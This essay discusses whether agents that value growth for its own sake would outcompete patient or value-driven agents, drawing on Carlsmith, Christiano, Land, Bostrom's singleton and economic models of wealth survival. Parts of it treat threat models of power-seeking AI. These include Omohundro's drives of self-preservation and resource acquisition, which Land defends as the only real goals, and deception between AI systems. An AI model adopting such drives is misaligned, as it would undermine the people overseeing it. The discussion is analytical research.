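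The gardeners and a paperclip maker would both agree not to burn galaxies, but the expander has no reason to join them. Carlsmith makes the same point about arms races, where an agent that loves having weapons won't give them up just because its neighbour offers to do the same. If a bargain is possible, the agents who want to use the galaxies negotiate from a weak position, because the waste hurts only them. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether burning a galaxy would make expansion any faster, which is a question of physics.

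No pure expanders exist today, as far as anyone knows. Someone in Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the first agents to value growth for its own sake would probably be "half-locusts", which have other goals too. Carlsmith thinks competition could still push agents toward pure expansion, because each small increase in how much they value power for its own sake may bring them a little more power.

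Suppose everyone earns 5 per cent a year. Hobbyists start with 90 per cent of all resources and spend 1 per cent of their holdings on their hobbies each year. Half-expanders start with 9 per cent and spend at half that rate, because they have come to enjoy growth itself. Pure expanders start with half a per cent and spend nothing. Perfectly patient agents also start with half a per cent and spend nothing, because they are waiting for a later age.

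| Years | Hobbyists | Half-expanders | Pure expanders | Patient agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 84.0% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 29.2% | 32.1% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 7.0% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The pure expanders don't need to be common at the start, and agents who only half value growth for its own sake still have an advantage for several centuries. Both results support Carlsmith. But the patient agents do exactly as well as the pure expanders, even though they don't value growth for its own sake.

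### Behaviour and motives

The table illustrates the main reply to the view that pure expanders will win. Selection acts on what agents do, and the replicator equation includes their shares and growth rates but not their reasons for growing. If a patient agent behaves exactly like a pure expander, it grows at the same rate, and its share relative to the expander's stays the same.

This also weakens Carlsmith's argument that competition rewards each step towards valuing power for its own sake. The half-expanders in the table gain on the hobbyists because they spend less, and they would gain just as much if they had become more patient instead. Valuing power for its own sake gives an agent an extra advantage only if it leads to behaviour that a patient agent wouldn't choose.

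A critic therefore has to describe a situation in which a patient agent does best by behaving differently from a pure expander, but loses share as a result. Such situations must keep recurring for the patient agent to lose nearly everything. The burning galaxies would be an example if the physics worked out. Carlsmith's other candidates include several from Christiano's list of exceptions, such as scruples, fragile human bodies and differences in how easily values spread by persuasion. He adds that an agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the work of keeping their goals fixed, and that someone who doesn't stop to think may act first, even if thinking would have changed his mind.

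A patient agent may keep its share by behaving like a pure expander, but if it has to do so for ever, it never gets to pursue its own goal. If two civilisations compete to grow for ever, one because it loves growth and the other because it hopes to hold a festival one day, the festival never takes place, and it makes no difference to anyone which of them owned more. Keeping its share is useful to a patient agent only if it can eventually spend some of it without losing the rest to an agent that is still growing.

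Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to search through every possible set of values and pick one that beats his own. He takes some hope from this, because whatever process produces real competitors may never produce the particular values that would defeat his.

There may also be no single set of values that beats all the others. As Carlsmith says, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. The pure expander is a less arbitrary choice than most, because competition would tend to produce agents that valued growth if valuing it brought an advantage. But the critic still has to show that it does.

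### Land's case against outside goals

The philosopher Nick Land would reject the distinction between means and ends that the reply depends on. His post "Against Orthogonality", quoted at length in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), starts from the "basic AI drives" described by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which include self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro argued that these drives help with almost any goal. Land says they are the only real purposes, because final goals have arisen in nature only from instrumental goals that grew out of proportion.

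Parental love is a possible example. Caring for children helped people pass on their genes, and most parents now care about their children without thinking about genetics. Land concludes that it is a mistake to think a goal stands outside intelligence and directs it. He also expects an intelligence devoted to improving itself to outcompete one that serves anything else.

Land's prediction about who will win doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The prediction presupposes that goals can vary, since minds that serve an outside goal must be possible before they can lose a competition.

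Land's account of where goals come from doesn't refute the thesis either. If love, justice and curiosity all began as aids to survival, then these aids have already become many different final goals, some of which people will die for. Pollack accepts that Land may be right about their origin, but says he is free to choose any goal, such as loving his neighbour, if there is nothing beyond nature. He adds that Land can't know there is nothing beyond nature, and that only God could supply a purpose that was more than a personal choice.

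Land has another argument that would count against the thesis if it worked. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land argues that to refuse this pill, Gandhi must trust something else more than he trusts intelligence to tell him what to do, which Land thinks is self-defeating.

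The example of Gandhi's pill shows that a mind's values might change as it becomes more intelligent. Different minds could still end up with very different values. The orthogonality thesis would be in serious trouble if every sufficiently intelligent mind ended up with the same goal, but the example doesn't show that. A reader of Land's essay also pointed out that Gandhi could instead look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values, or first work out what preserving them would mean.

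But looking for a safer pill takes time, and someone who doesn't care what he turns into can take the first one immediately. This gives the critic a case where two agents with different goals should behave differently. It's a better argument that some goals are a handicap than Land's claim that no other purposes are real.

The advantage, though, goes to an agent that wants intelligence above everything else, because only that agent can take the pill without hesitation. A pure expander should worry that the pill might make it lose interest in growing. But the agent that wants intelligence has a handicap too, because it might use the energy of a whole star to prove theorems that don't help it reach the next one. It wants the theorems for their own sake, so proving them is consumption, just as knitting is for a hobbyist. An expander that learned only what it needed would gain on it, unless further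 intelligence always helped expansion enough to justify the resources it took.

### What a world of pure expanders might contain

Carlsmith came to regret calling the pure expanders "locusts", because the name makes them sound like pests. They also wouldn't be mindless. Unlike locusts, they would plan their harvests, and they wouldn't kill what they depend on, the way a cancer does. In the ForeCast interview, he says that agents that want to take over the universe have to build very good spaceships, so they will need science and a great deal of intelligence. His host suggested that if they won, their world might be drab but probably wouldn't be "grey goo", a mass of mindless replicators.

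One of Carlsmith's listeners wondered whether a clever expander might release a stupid, fast-spreading blight in every galaxy. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but thought intelligence would still be an advantage in the long run if the blight had to fight clever rivals or solve new problems.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness. Bostrom suggests that human-like minds may be efficient only because of the limits of human neurons. Computers can copy and connect parts of minds in ways that brains can't, so the best designs for computer minds may be quite different and feel nothing. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether expanders will be conscious. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, they will be, because they need that understanding. If consciousness requires something more specific, competition may remove it if minds work as well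 without it.

If the expanders are conscious, they may not enjoy what they do. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns against concluding that they would be miserable by imagining ourselves working for ever and never seeing our families again, because a mind built for work needn't share our feelings about it. He thinks it slightly more relevant to ask how people feel, on average, while they are working. Carlsmith considers the possibility that pleasure is closely connected to getting what one wants, which expanders would sometimes do. He finds this less convincing than the corresponding argument about consciousness, and he also takes seriously the possibility that the most competitive arrangement involves a great deal of suffering.

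Cooperation has better prospects, because two expanders of similar strength can gain by trading and keeping their promises. But neither has much reason to be kind to someone weak, and both would still go to war if they stood to gain from it. One listener objected that market competition often rewards people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. Two machines, one with the goal of making staples and the other paperclips, could trade with each other in a world that contained nobody else.

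Opinions also differ about how varied the resulting universe would be. If there is one best way to grow, all survivors may end up using it, and the universe could become as repetitive as one full of paperclips. If the best strategy depends on what neighbours do, a changing ecosystem with many ways of life may develop instead. Such a world might also contain some beauty. A gazelle is beautiful partly because it has to run fast, although Carlsmith finds missiles less attractive and factories only all right.

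Very intelligent beings might discover what is truly good and start to care about it, but Carlsmith doubts that this would stop agents who value growth for its own sake from pulling ahead, even if there are moral truths and knowing them motivates people. He compares morality with mathematics. Being right about mathematics usually helps an agent gain power, because it helps with science. But if being wrong about one branch made agents more powerful, enough selection would leave survivors who were brilliant at everything else but either wrong about that branch or too weak-willed to act on the truth. The same would happen to moral motivation if it made agents less powerful.

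Most of the pessimism rests on a general point about selecting for one thing when you want another. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is unlikely to be the best player. Likewise, power and goodness may be correlated in ordinary circumstances but not under extreme competition. The optimist's best answer is that some good things can't be separated from power. For example, if consciousness is part of how any capable mind works, competition can't produce capable minds without it.

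Carlsmith compares a world of agents who value only growth to nature today, which has good and bad points and appalls some people. He thinks such a world might be tolerable, but that the risk that it would be extremely bad is too high to let competition run unchecked.

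## The view that competition must be restrained by agreement or authority

Anyone who shares Carlsmith's worry about unchecked competition need not decide whether patient agents can keep up with pure expanders. If patient agents and their allies hold most of the resources, they can stop the expanders instead of copying them. Even Christiano, who thinks copying mostly works, expects that a large majority could stop the expanders.

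The majority might have plenty of time to restrain an expander. Suppose the expander starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows at 5 per cent a year, while everyone else grows at 4. After a century the others still hold 38 times as much, and the expander needs about 480 years to catch up. If the side with more resources wins a fight, the majority could win one at any point before then, as long as it notices the problem and agrees to act.

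Christiano's milder suggestion is to tax those who save. Suppose a patient agent that consumes a little grows at 4 per cent a year, an expander of equal size grows at 5, and a government moves 0.5 per cent of the expander's holdings to the patient agent every year. Both then grow at 4.5 per cent and keep equal shares. If the patient agent had only a quarter of the total, the expander would be three times as large, so the same tax would add 1.5 per cent a year to the patient agent's holdings. The shares would then drift back to half each.

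It is hard to decide whom to tax. A perfectly patient agent saves everything, just as an expander does, so a tax collector who sees only their accounts would charge them equally. The tax protects agents who consume from agents who save, whatever the savings are for. To spare the patient agent, the government would have to know what each saver ultimately wants, or tax something that only expanders do.

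The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel want to tax wealth for a different reason. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, almost everything could eventually belong to whoever is richest when that happens, or to their heirs. They think only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become extraordinarily generous. Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up with all the galaxies. Christiano had hoped that patience would help altruists, but Trammell and Patel treat patient investors as a source of inequality. A reply, Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), objects that the argument conflates several questions, including who ultimately bears a tax and whether countries can coordinate.

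### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom also proposed a tax, after rejecting the more obvious idea of preventing dangerous agents from arising. He thinks uploads could avoid random copying errors by checking each copy before running it, but they would still change as they learned, enhanced themselves and combined parts of their minds in new ways. Preventing every undesirable change might require a society in which nobody could experiment. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could.

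He therefore suggests that a government could tax uploads for outsourcing their thinking and subsidise minds that stay conscious and enjoy themselves. Uploads would still outsource the tasks where outsourcing helped most, and the government could set the rate high enough for the other minds to thrive.

A single country couldn't keep this up, because it would grow more slowly than a neighbour that cared only about output. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code whose followers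 favoured one another so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join.

A singleton must have no outside competitors, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. It must also prevent internal challenges, including from its own colonists, who may be too far away to supervise. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on. The singleton could delay colonisation until it knew how to do this, and keep improving its checks so that the probability of defection approached zero.

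The chance of a successful rebellion would have to fall quickly for the singleton to have a real chance of lasting for ever. Suppose it is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. It approaches zero, but the singleton's chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1), so it almost certainly falls in the end. If the chances of rebellion are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the singleton has a one-in-two chance of lasting for ever.

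### How control might come about

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because people have moved from small bands to city-states, nations and international organisations. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a small part of the time Earth can still support life.

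Assadi is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or start farming. This could happen even if no one valued growth for its own sake.

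He considers three ways to avoid such a future. The first is a world government, which countries might form voluntarily, but existing global bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refuse to help a country with civilian nuclear power if it seems to be building a bomb, but it can't send an army. The second is for one country to conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and similar growth might raise the share of a country that already had 15 per cent to 95. But several countries might speed up together, and a poor country with nuclear weapons can be hard to conquer.

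The second way is for independent powers to coordinate. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They enforced the system themselves. States have done something similar to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Harder cases require trust. Assadi discusses having each side deposit money that it forfeits if it cheats, or having rivals jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, though someone might sabotage the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that was meant to look honest to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi thinks it's too early to be confident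 that future technology will favour honesty over deception, even between AI systems that can show each other their code.

The third way is for defence to become so much easier than attack that each group can ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. If someone gives the first an even chance of being missing, and each of the others an even chance if those before it are missing, the minimum is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5 per cent, assuming that humanity survives. To get it below 1 per cent with equal confidence at each step, she would have to be more than 78 per cent sure of each. Assadi doesn't offer figures, but the calculation supports his claim that dismissing the danger requires a lot of confidence about the distant future.

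### Can anyone pay an expander to hold back?

Agents coordinate most easily when they all dislike the same waste, but an agent that values only expansion doesn't mind burning galaxies. Carlsmith compares holding back first, in the hope that such an agent will follow, to cooperating with a computer program that always cheats.

But the patient agent could offer the expander territory. In the earlier race for 100 unclaimed units, the expander had nothing to gain from an agreement to travel slowly and take 50 each, because it would take 50 by racing anyway. If the patient agent instead offers it 60 units on the condition that both travel slowly, the expander gets 10 more than it would by racing. The patient agent gets 40 instead of the 30 it would have left after using fuel in a race, so both are better off by their own standards.

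Any division that gives the expander more than 50 but less than 70 units has this result, if the expander cares only about how much it ends up with. If it also wants the ground soon, or enjoys burning things, it will demand more, and there may be no division that both accept. So an expander has no reason to agree just to expand less, but some would agree to waste less in return for more ground.

The patient agent has more to use than it would have had after a race, but it now holds 40 per cent of the ground instead of half. If the two agents divide every later frontier in the same way, its share will settle near 40 per cent. If the expander uses its extra strength to demand better terms each time, the patient agent's share could fall much further.

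Assadi describes the same problem between countries. Two countries may agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and could avoid the war by giving it 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from coming back for the rest, which a pure expander would always want. Such deals also give patient agents a reason to pose as expanders, since expanders get the larger portion.

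Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes two groups, one that wants a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia and one that wants as much happiness as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A patient agent that would be content with one galaxy could make the same deal with an expander, if it had some way to keep the expander out afterwards.

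Groups can also gain from trade if they value different places or want things at different times. Sometimes they can even share. A group that values bliss and another that values wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. Forethought expects much smaller gains when both sides always value each additional galaxy as much as the one before and don't care when they get it. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy people therefore has little to gain from bargaining with an expander. Even if neither makes threats, they can do little more than avoid waste and divide the territory.

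### What restraint could cost

If bargaining fails, restraining competition requires force or the threat of it. Carlsmith says this might involve forbidding people to create agents that value growth for its own sake, and limiting reproduction, technology, military power or the settlement of space. It might also mean destroying new kinds of agent before they become strong enough to resist, which he compares to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He still favours a good deal of restraint on expanders, but wants people to recognise how frightening it is.

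The obvious danger is tyranny. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. Bostrom notes that nobody could rely on these checks under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* makes a similar point about people who now "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says that a global tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule for a dictator to follow than "avoid all change that threatens me".

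Well-meaning governments might stagnate too. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that firms, empires and software systems tend to decay, while open industries and living nature keep innovating. He asks which of these global governance resembles. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may have helped human culture adapt by leaving more room for competition. A highly competent government could pursue a bad goal for longer before anything forced it to stop, but it could also correct bad habits faster if it had the right goals.

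Bostrom answers that a singleton could deliberately keep many different societies inside it. That would preserve some of the benefits of competition, because the societies could learn from one another and people could move between them. This variety wouldn't help much if the central authority itself had gone wrong.

Carlsmith warns against comparing unrestrained competition with one's favourite form of control, because people who ask for more control may get a much worse form of it. Even a good form would need extraordinary foresight, since competition can start again inside governments, companies and perhaps individual minds.

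### Rivals outside the agreement

No agreement on Earth would bind an alien civilisation. In the discussion after Carlsmith's talk, someone asked whether people who had restrained themselves would lose to aliens who hadn't. He answered that if they met a fully grown civilisation of power maximisers, they would lose or get caught in wasteful arms races. He doubts that they will meet one, because he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe very large. Assadi sets the issue aside, but notes that the problem would return each time civilisations from different planets met.

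Restraining competition within a civilisation doesn't have to weaken it against others. Suppose internal arms races waste 2 per cent of its wealth every year. If a singleton ends them and spends 1 per cent on things people enjoy, the civilisation grows faster. But if the singleton also discourages invention, or keeps everyone at home for a million years while it perfects its control over colonists, the civilisation loses ground to alien rivals and may not find out how far behind it is until they meet.

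### How much restraint is enough

Another member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except the wish to grow for its own sake. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be much easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but he would first want to check the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage.

Bostrom would restrain only the joyless agents that reduced the room for conscious, playful minds. He thinks many of the others would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. He also thinks a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disrupted anyone's life, and that it could permit experiments because it could step in later if one went wrong.

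A singleton could also restrain actions instead of values. If expanders gain their advantage by burning galaxies, the singleton could forbid that. The paperclip makers and the utilitarians would both support the rule, and enforcing it would not require knowing an expander's motives. If the advantage comes from arriving first, the singleton could divide unclaimed space in advance, so that speed gained no extra territory. This would also deal with half-expanders, who would be hard to identify by their motives.

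Rules like these would leave most people free to live as they chose, but a singleton would still need the power to detect and stop violations in any galaxy it governed. It could use the same power to enforce far more intrusive rules.

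## What consumption, impatience and attitudes to risk cost

A patient agent could lose most of its share through consumption alone, even under a rule against burning galaxies. How much it loses depends on whether it falls behind once or keeps falling behind.

### Paying once and paying every year

In Christiano's example, careless humans invest only a tenth of their resources for the long run. The AI's influence rises once, from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and then stays there for a century or a million years because everything still invested grows at the same rate. The AI would reach half only if humans invested just 1 of their 99 units.

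The builder that consumes 1 per cent of its wealth every year keeps falling behind the expander. By year 241 it is as far behind as if it had thrown away nine-tenths of its wealth at the start, and by year 500 its share is below 1 per cent.

The builder would lose no share if it saved the same consumption for the end. Suppose it invests everything until year 500, when the contest is over and nobody can take resources from anyone else. It holds half of all resources throughout. It can then consume 99.2 per cent of what it has and still have about as much left as if it had consumed a little every year. At a return of 5 per cent, each unit it invested at the start instead of consuming has grown to 39 billion. An agent that doesn't mind when it consumes loses nothing by waiting, provided the contest ends, which is less obvious on an expanding frontier.

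Some consumption can't wait, because people have to eat, but if the amount is fixed, it causes only a limited loss of share. An agent with 100 units, a 5 per cent return and a need for 1 unit a year could set aside 20 units, live off the returns for ever, and reinvest all the returns on the other 80, as an agent that values only growth would. Against a rival that started with 100, its share would settle at 44 per cent. Its share would fall towards zero only if its needs kept growing in proportion to its wealth.

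### The most patient household

Economists have studied the compounding loss for almost a century, mostly by asking what happens when some people are more impatient than others. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that owned all the capital and impatient ones that owned none. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), Becker proved a version of this for an economy in which nothing changes from year to year. The households in his model live forever, have constant discount rates, and can't borrow against future wages.

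A household with a discount rate of 3 per cent wants to save more when capital earns above 3 per cent, and to live off its savings when capital earns less. Suppose another household has a discount rate of 2 per cent. While machines are scarce, they earn a lot and both households may save. As machines become plentiful, each new one adds less and the return falls. Once the return drops below 3 per cent, the impatient household begins to run down its capital. The patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 2 per cent, by which time the impatient household has only its wages.

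Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved the conjecture in Ramsey's original setting, where time is continuous. They found that the economy always approaches the same steady state, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. Hayashi calls the long-run implication of such models "uneasy".

If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to a household (economists call this logarithmic utility), the household consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, equal to its discount rate. Wealth here includes the value of future wages. A household that discounts at 3 per cent therefore consumes an extra 1 per cent of its wealth each year compared with one that discounts at 2 per cent. The same gap left the builder with almost nothing after 500 years.

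An agent can also be very patient by human standards and still lose its share to a more patient one. A household with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, which is extraordinarily low for a human being, would lose half its wealth relative to a perfectly patient rival about every 700 years. Over a million years, even a gap of a thousandth of a percentage point between their discount rates would reduce the household's relative wealth by a factor of about 22,000.

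The result depends on who is in the economy. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy where new people keep arriving with no wealth and existing households ignore their welfare. When machines can replace workers fairly easily, this economy may settle into either Ramsey's division or a state where less patient households keep some of the capital.

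### The price of being wrong

Households in Ramsey's model know the future, but real investors don't, and those who misjudge it lose money to those who judge it better. Milton Friedman and others argued that markets would therefore move wealth towards people who behave rationally. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) survey attempts to turn this argument into theorems, including several of their own.

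Their main theorem concerns a fixed number of traders who live for ever and care about their own consumption. Each extra unit of consumption is worth less to a trader than the one before, and its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The economy's total output stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. Markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event. In the simplest version, each event has the same probability every period, and the traders' beliefs about these probabilities never change.

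Each trader then has a survival index:

s = ln β − I

β is the discount factor, the weight the trader gives to a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. I measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. To calculate it, take each event's true probability, multiply it by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability the trader believes in, and add up the results. An accurate trader has an I of zero. The theorem is that any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, in the sense that his consumption falls towards nothing.

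Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, and one trader thinks it is fair. His I is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02, so his mistake lowers his index about as much as two percentage points of impatience would. He can still outlast a rival who knows the true odds if he is patient enough. If his discount factor is 0.98 and hers is 0.95, his index is −0.040 and hers is −0.051. He ends up with all the wealth, and the market settles on his incorrect odds.

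If the two are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, each head multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.6/0.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. A statistician deciding which of them was right would update the odds by the same factors. If they had the same beliefs, both factors would be 1 and the ratio would never change, which is a small, exact case of patient agents keeping their shares.

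A tie in the index does not guarantee a steady share. Suppose a coin comes up heads about 60 per cent of the time. A trader who puts the chance of heads at about 69 per cent is then as wrong as one who thinks the coin is fair. If these two are equally patient and nobody else is trading, neither vanishes, but each repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to owning everything.

Traders who learn from experience can still lose to others who have less to learn. Blume and Easley compare traders who all eventually learn the truth but start with different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. The trader with more unknowns has a share of wealth that shrinks toward zero, though slowly. One extra unknown cuts a trader's relative wealth by roughly a factor of ten between period 100 and period 10,000.

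Attitudes to risk don't appear in this index because the traders' own bets determine the odds. If everyone is accurate and total output never changes, the odds match the true probabilities, so no bet makes money on average and a cautious trader loses nothing by refusing them all. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper established this result for any bounded economy with complete markets. Sandroni had found in 2000, for a more specific economy, that when traders are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those with accurate beliefs survive.

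Complete markets are a demanding assumption, and Blume and Easley show that without them a trader with mistaken beliefs can gain on an equally patient trader with correct ones. Both traders save by buying an asset that doubles their money. She knows this, but he thinks it triples his money, and under the preferences in the example he saves more because of his mistake. She would like to bet against him, but no such bet is available. They start with equal wealth. He grows richer even though the asset keeps returning less than he expects, and after ten periods she has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth.

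### Growth changes the answer

Most arguments about patient agents assume that resources will increase enormously, so an economy with a fixed ceiling is not a very good model for them. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found a survival index for an economy that grows without limit. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, write it as

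κ = ρ + γ(μ − σ²/2) + δ²/2

and here the agent with the lowest index takes over.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | The agent's discount rate |
| γ | How fast extra consumption loses value as the agent gets richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of another unit; if γ is 2, it quarters it |
| μ − σ²/2 | The economy's typical long-run growth rate. μ is average growth and σ is its volatility, which drags on growth because a 10 per cent fall more than cancels a 10 per cent rise |
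| δ | The agent's error about average growth, divided by σ |

The model assumes complete markets and growth with a constant average and volatility. Its agents disagree about average growth but not volatility, and they never correct their errors. Each agent's γ stays the same however rich it becomes.

Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the name is misleading here, because γ would affect survival even without risk. Someone who expects to be much richer in fifty years would gain less from an extra unit of consumption then than now, so she consumes more today. A high γ therefore has the same effect as impatience in a growing economy, but in a shrinking one it helps her survive, because she saves for when she will be poorer.

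If growth averages 2.02 per cent and volatility is 2 per cent, typical growth is 2 per cent. An accurate agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent and a γ of 3 then has an index of 1 + 3 × 2, or 7 per cent. A second accurate agent is twice as impatient, with a discount rate of 2 per cent, but has a γ of 1. The second agent takes over because its index is lower, at 4 per cent. If the economy didn't grow, the first agent would take over instead.

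Mistaken beliefs can reduce an investor's share surprisingly slowly. If he overestimates growth by a tenth of a percentage point, his δ is 0.05, which adds an eighth of a percentage point to his index. With a γ of 1, he would typically take about 550 years to lose half his consumption relative to an otherwise identical rival with accurate beliefs. If her γ were 1.1 instead of 1, she would lose this advantage and eventually everything. Yan called selection against wrong beliefs "excessively slow" and found that slight differences in preferences could let a badly mistaken investor win.

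Agents with a low γ also take bigger risks, but in this economy they save enough to make up for it. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.5 is tiny compared with a rival whose γ is 1, and both discount at 3 per cent. The tiny agent's riskier investments reduce its typical annual growth by 0.02 percentage points. But it consumes only about 1 per cent of its wealth a year, compared with its rival's 3 per cent, so it gains share quickly.

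An agent can lose nearly all its share in this model and still affect some prices. Cvitanić and colleagues find that the agent most willing to save determines the interest rate on the longest loans, even if another agent takes over the economy, because no one else values payments in the distant future as highly. This influence wouldn't make up for the lost share if a utilitarian needed the resources themselves.

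### When both survive

In the models so far, a lasting gap between agents usually leaves one winner, but Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found conditions under which two agents with different beliefs both survive. The agents have the same preferences, disagree about average growth and never change their minds. Growth in his economy also has a constant average and volatility.

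The preferences make the difference. In Yan's model, γ determines both how much an agent dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to consume unevenly over time. Borovička uses preferences with a separate number for each, so an agent can strongly dislike risk and still be willing to wait.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the paper, explains the test for survival. The test starts with one agent who has lost almost everything, so that prices depend only on the other. If the poor agent's wealth then grows faster than the rich agent's, the poor agent recovers. If each agent would recover from this position, both survive. An optimist may recover because he holds more of his wealth in risky assets, which earn more on average, and because he expects such good returns that he saves more. But large positions also make his wealth more volatile and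 reduce its typical growth.

The lecture's formulas give some odd results. Suppose volatility is 2 per cent, risk aversion is 5, and both agents are fairly willing to shift consumption over time (their elasticity of substitution is 1.5). An optimist who overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points drives out an accurate agent, but if he overestimates it by 0.4 points, both survive. In the second case, the wealth of whichever agent was near ruin would grow faster than the other's, by about 0.6 points a year for the optimist and 0.4 points for the accurate agent.

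QuantEcon shows that both agents can survive only if their aversion to risk is stronger than their aversion to uneven consumption. When the reverse is true, in some cases either agent might take over, depending on luck. In Borovička's model, agents can differ permanently without one eventually taking everything, though critics of strategy-stealing tend to imagine that any lasting difference will have that result. The agents' shares still fluctuate, and neither is guaranteed to keep half.

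### A bet worth taking

When agents trade only with one another, their bets move the odds. An agent that explores new territory or tries out a new technology may face odds that nobody sets. Suppose that it can repeatedly bet on the 60 per cent coin at even money. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds its wealth typically grows at the rate

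g = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) equals 0.4/(1 − f), which gives a stake of 20 per cent. Gamblers know this as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Here is how an agent that starts with 100 units would do over ten rounds:

| Stake each round | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 122 | 116 | 0 |
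| 20% | 148 | 122 | 0 |
| 40% | 216 | 98 | 0 |
| 100% | 619 | 0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything every round gives the best average result. An agent that does this has only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of surviving ten rounds, but if it survives, it has 102,400 units.

An agent has a linear goal if each extra unit is worth as much to it as the one before. A utilitarian who wants as many happy people as possible might have such a goal, since the billionth happy person matters as much as the first. If she cares only about the average number across possible outcomes, she should stake everything, even though she will probably lose, because doing so produces on average four times as many happy people as the Kelly rule.

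Other agents bet too little to keep up. Someone whose γ is 2 stakes only 10 per cent of his wealth. If he starts level with a Kelly bettor, he will typically have about 8 per cent of their combined wealth after 500 rounds. The extreme case is an agent with a saturating goal, which more resources stop serving after a point. A man who wants only one library that costs 100 units, and has 100 units, has no reason to bet. He can have his library, but his share of total wealth will shrink as those who keep betting well grow richer.

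After enough rounds, most of the agents who still have substantial wealth will have bet as if each doubling of their wealth were worth the same to them. Dutta and Radner found a similar result for firms, which Blume and Easley describe. Firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly fail in the end, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting for ever. Practically all the old firms would therefore be ones that hadn't been maximising profits.

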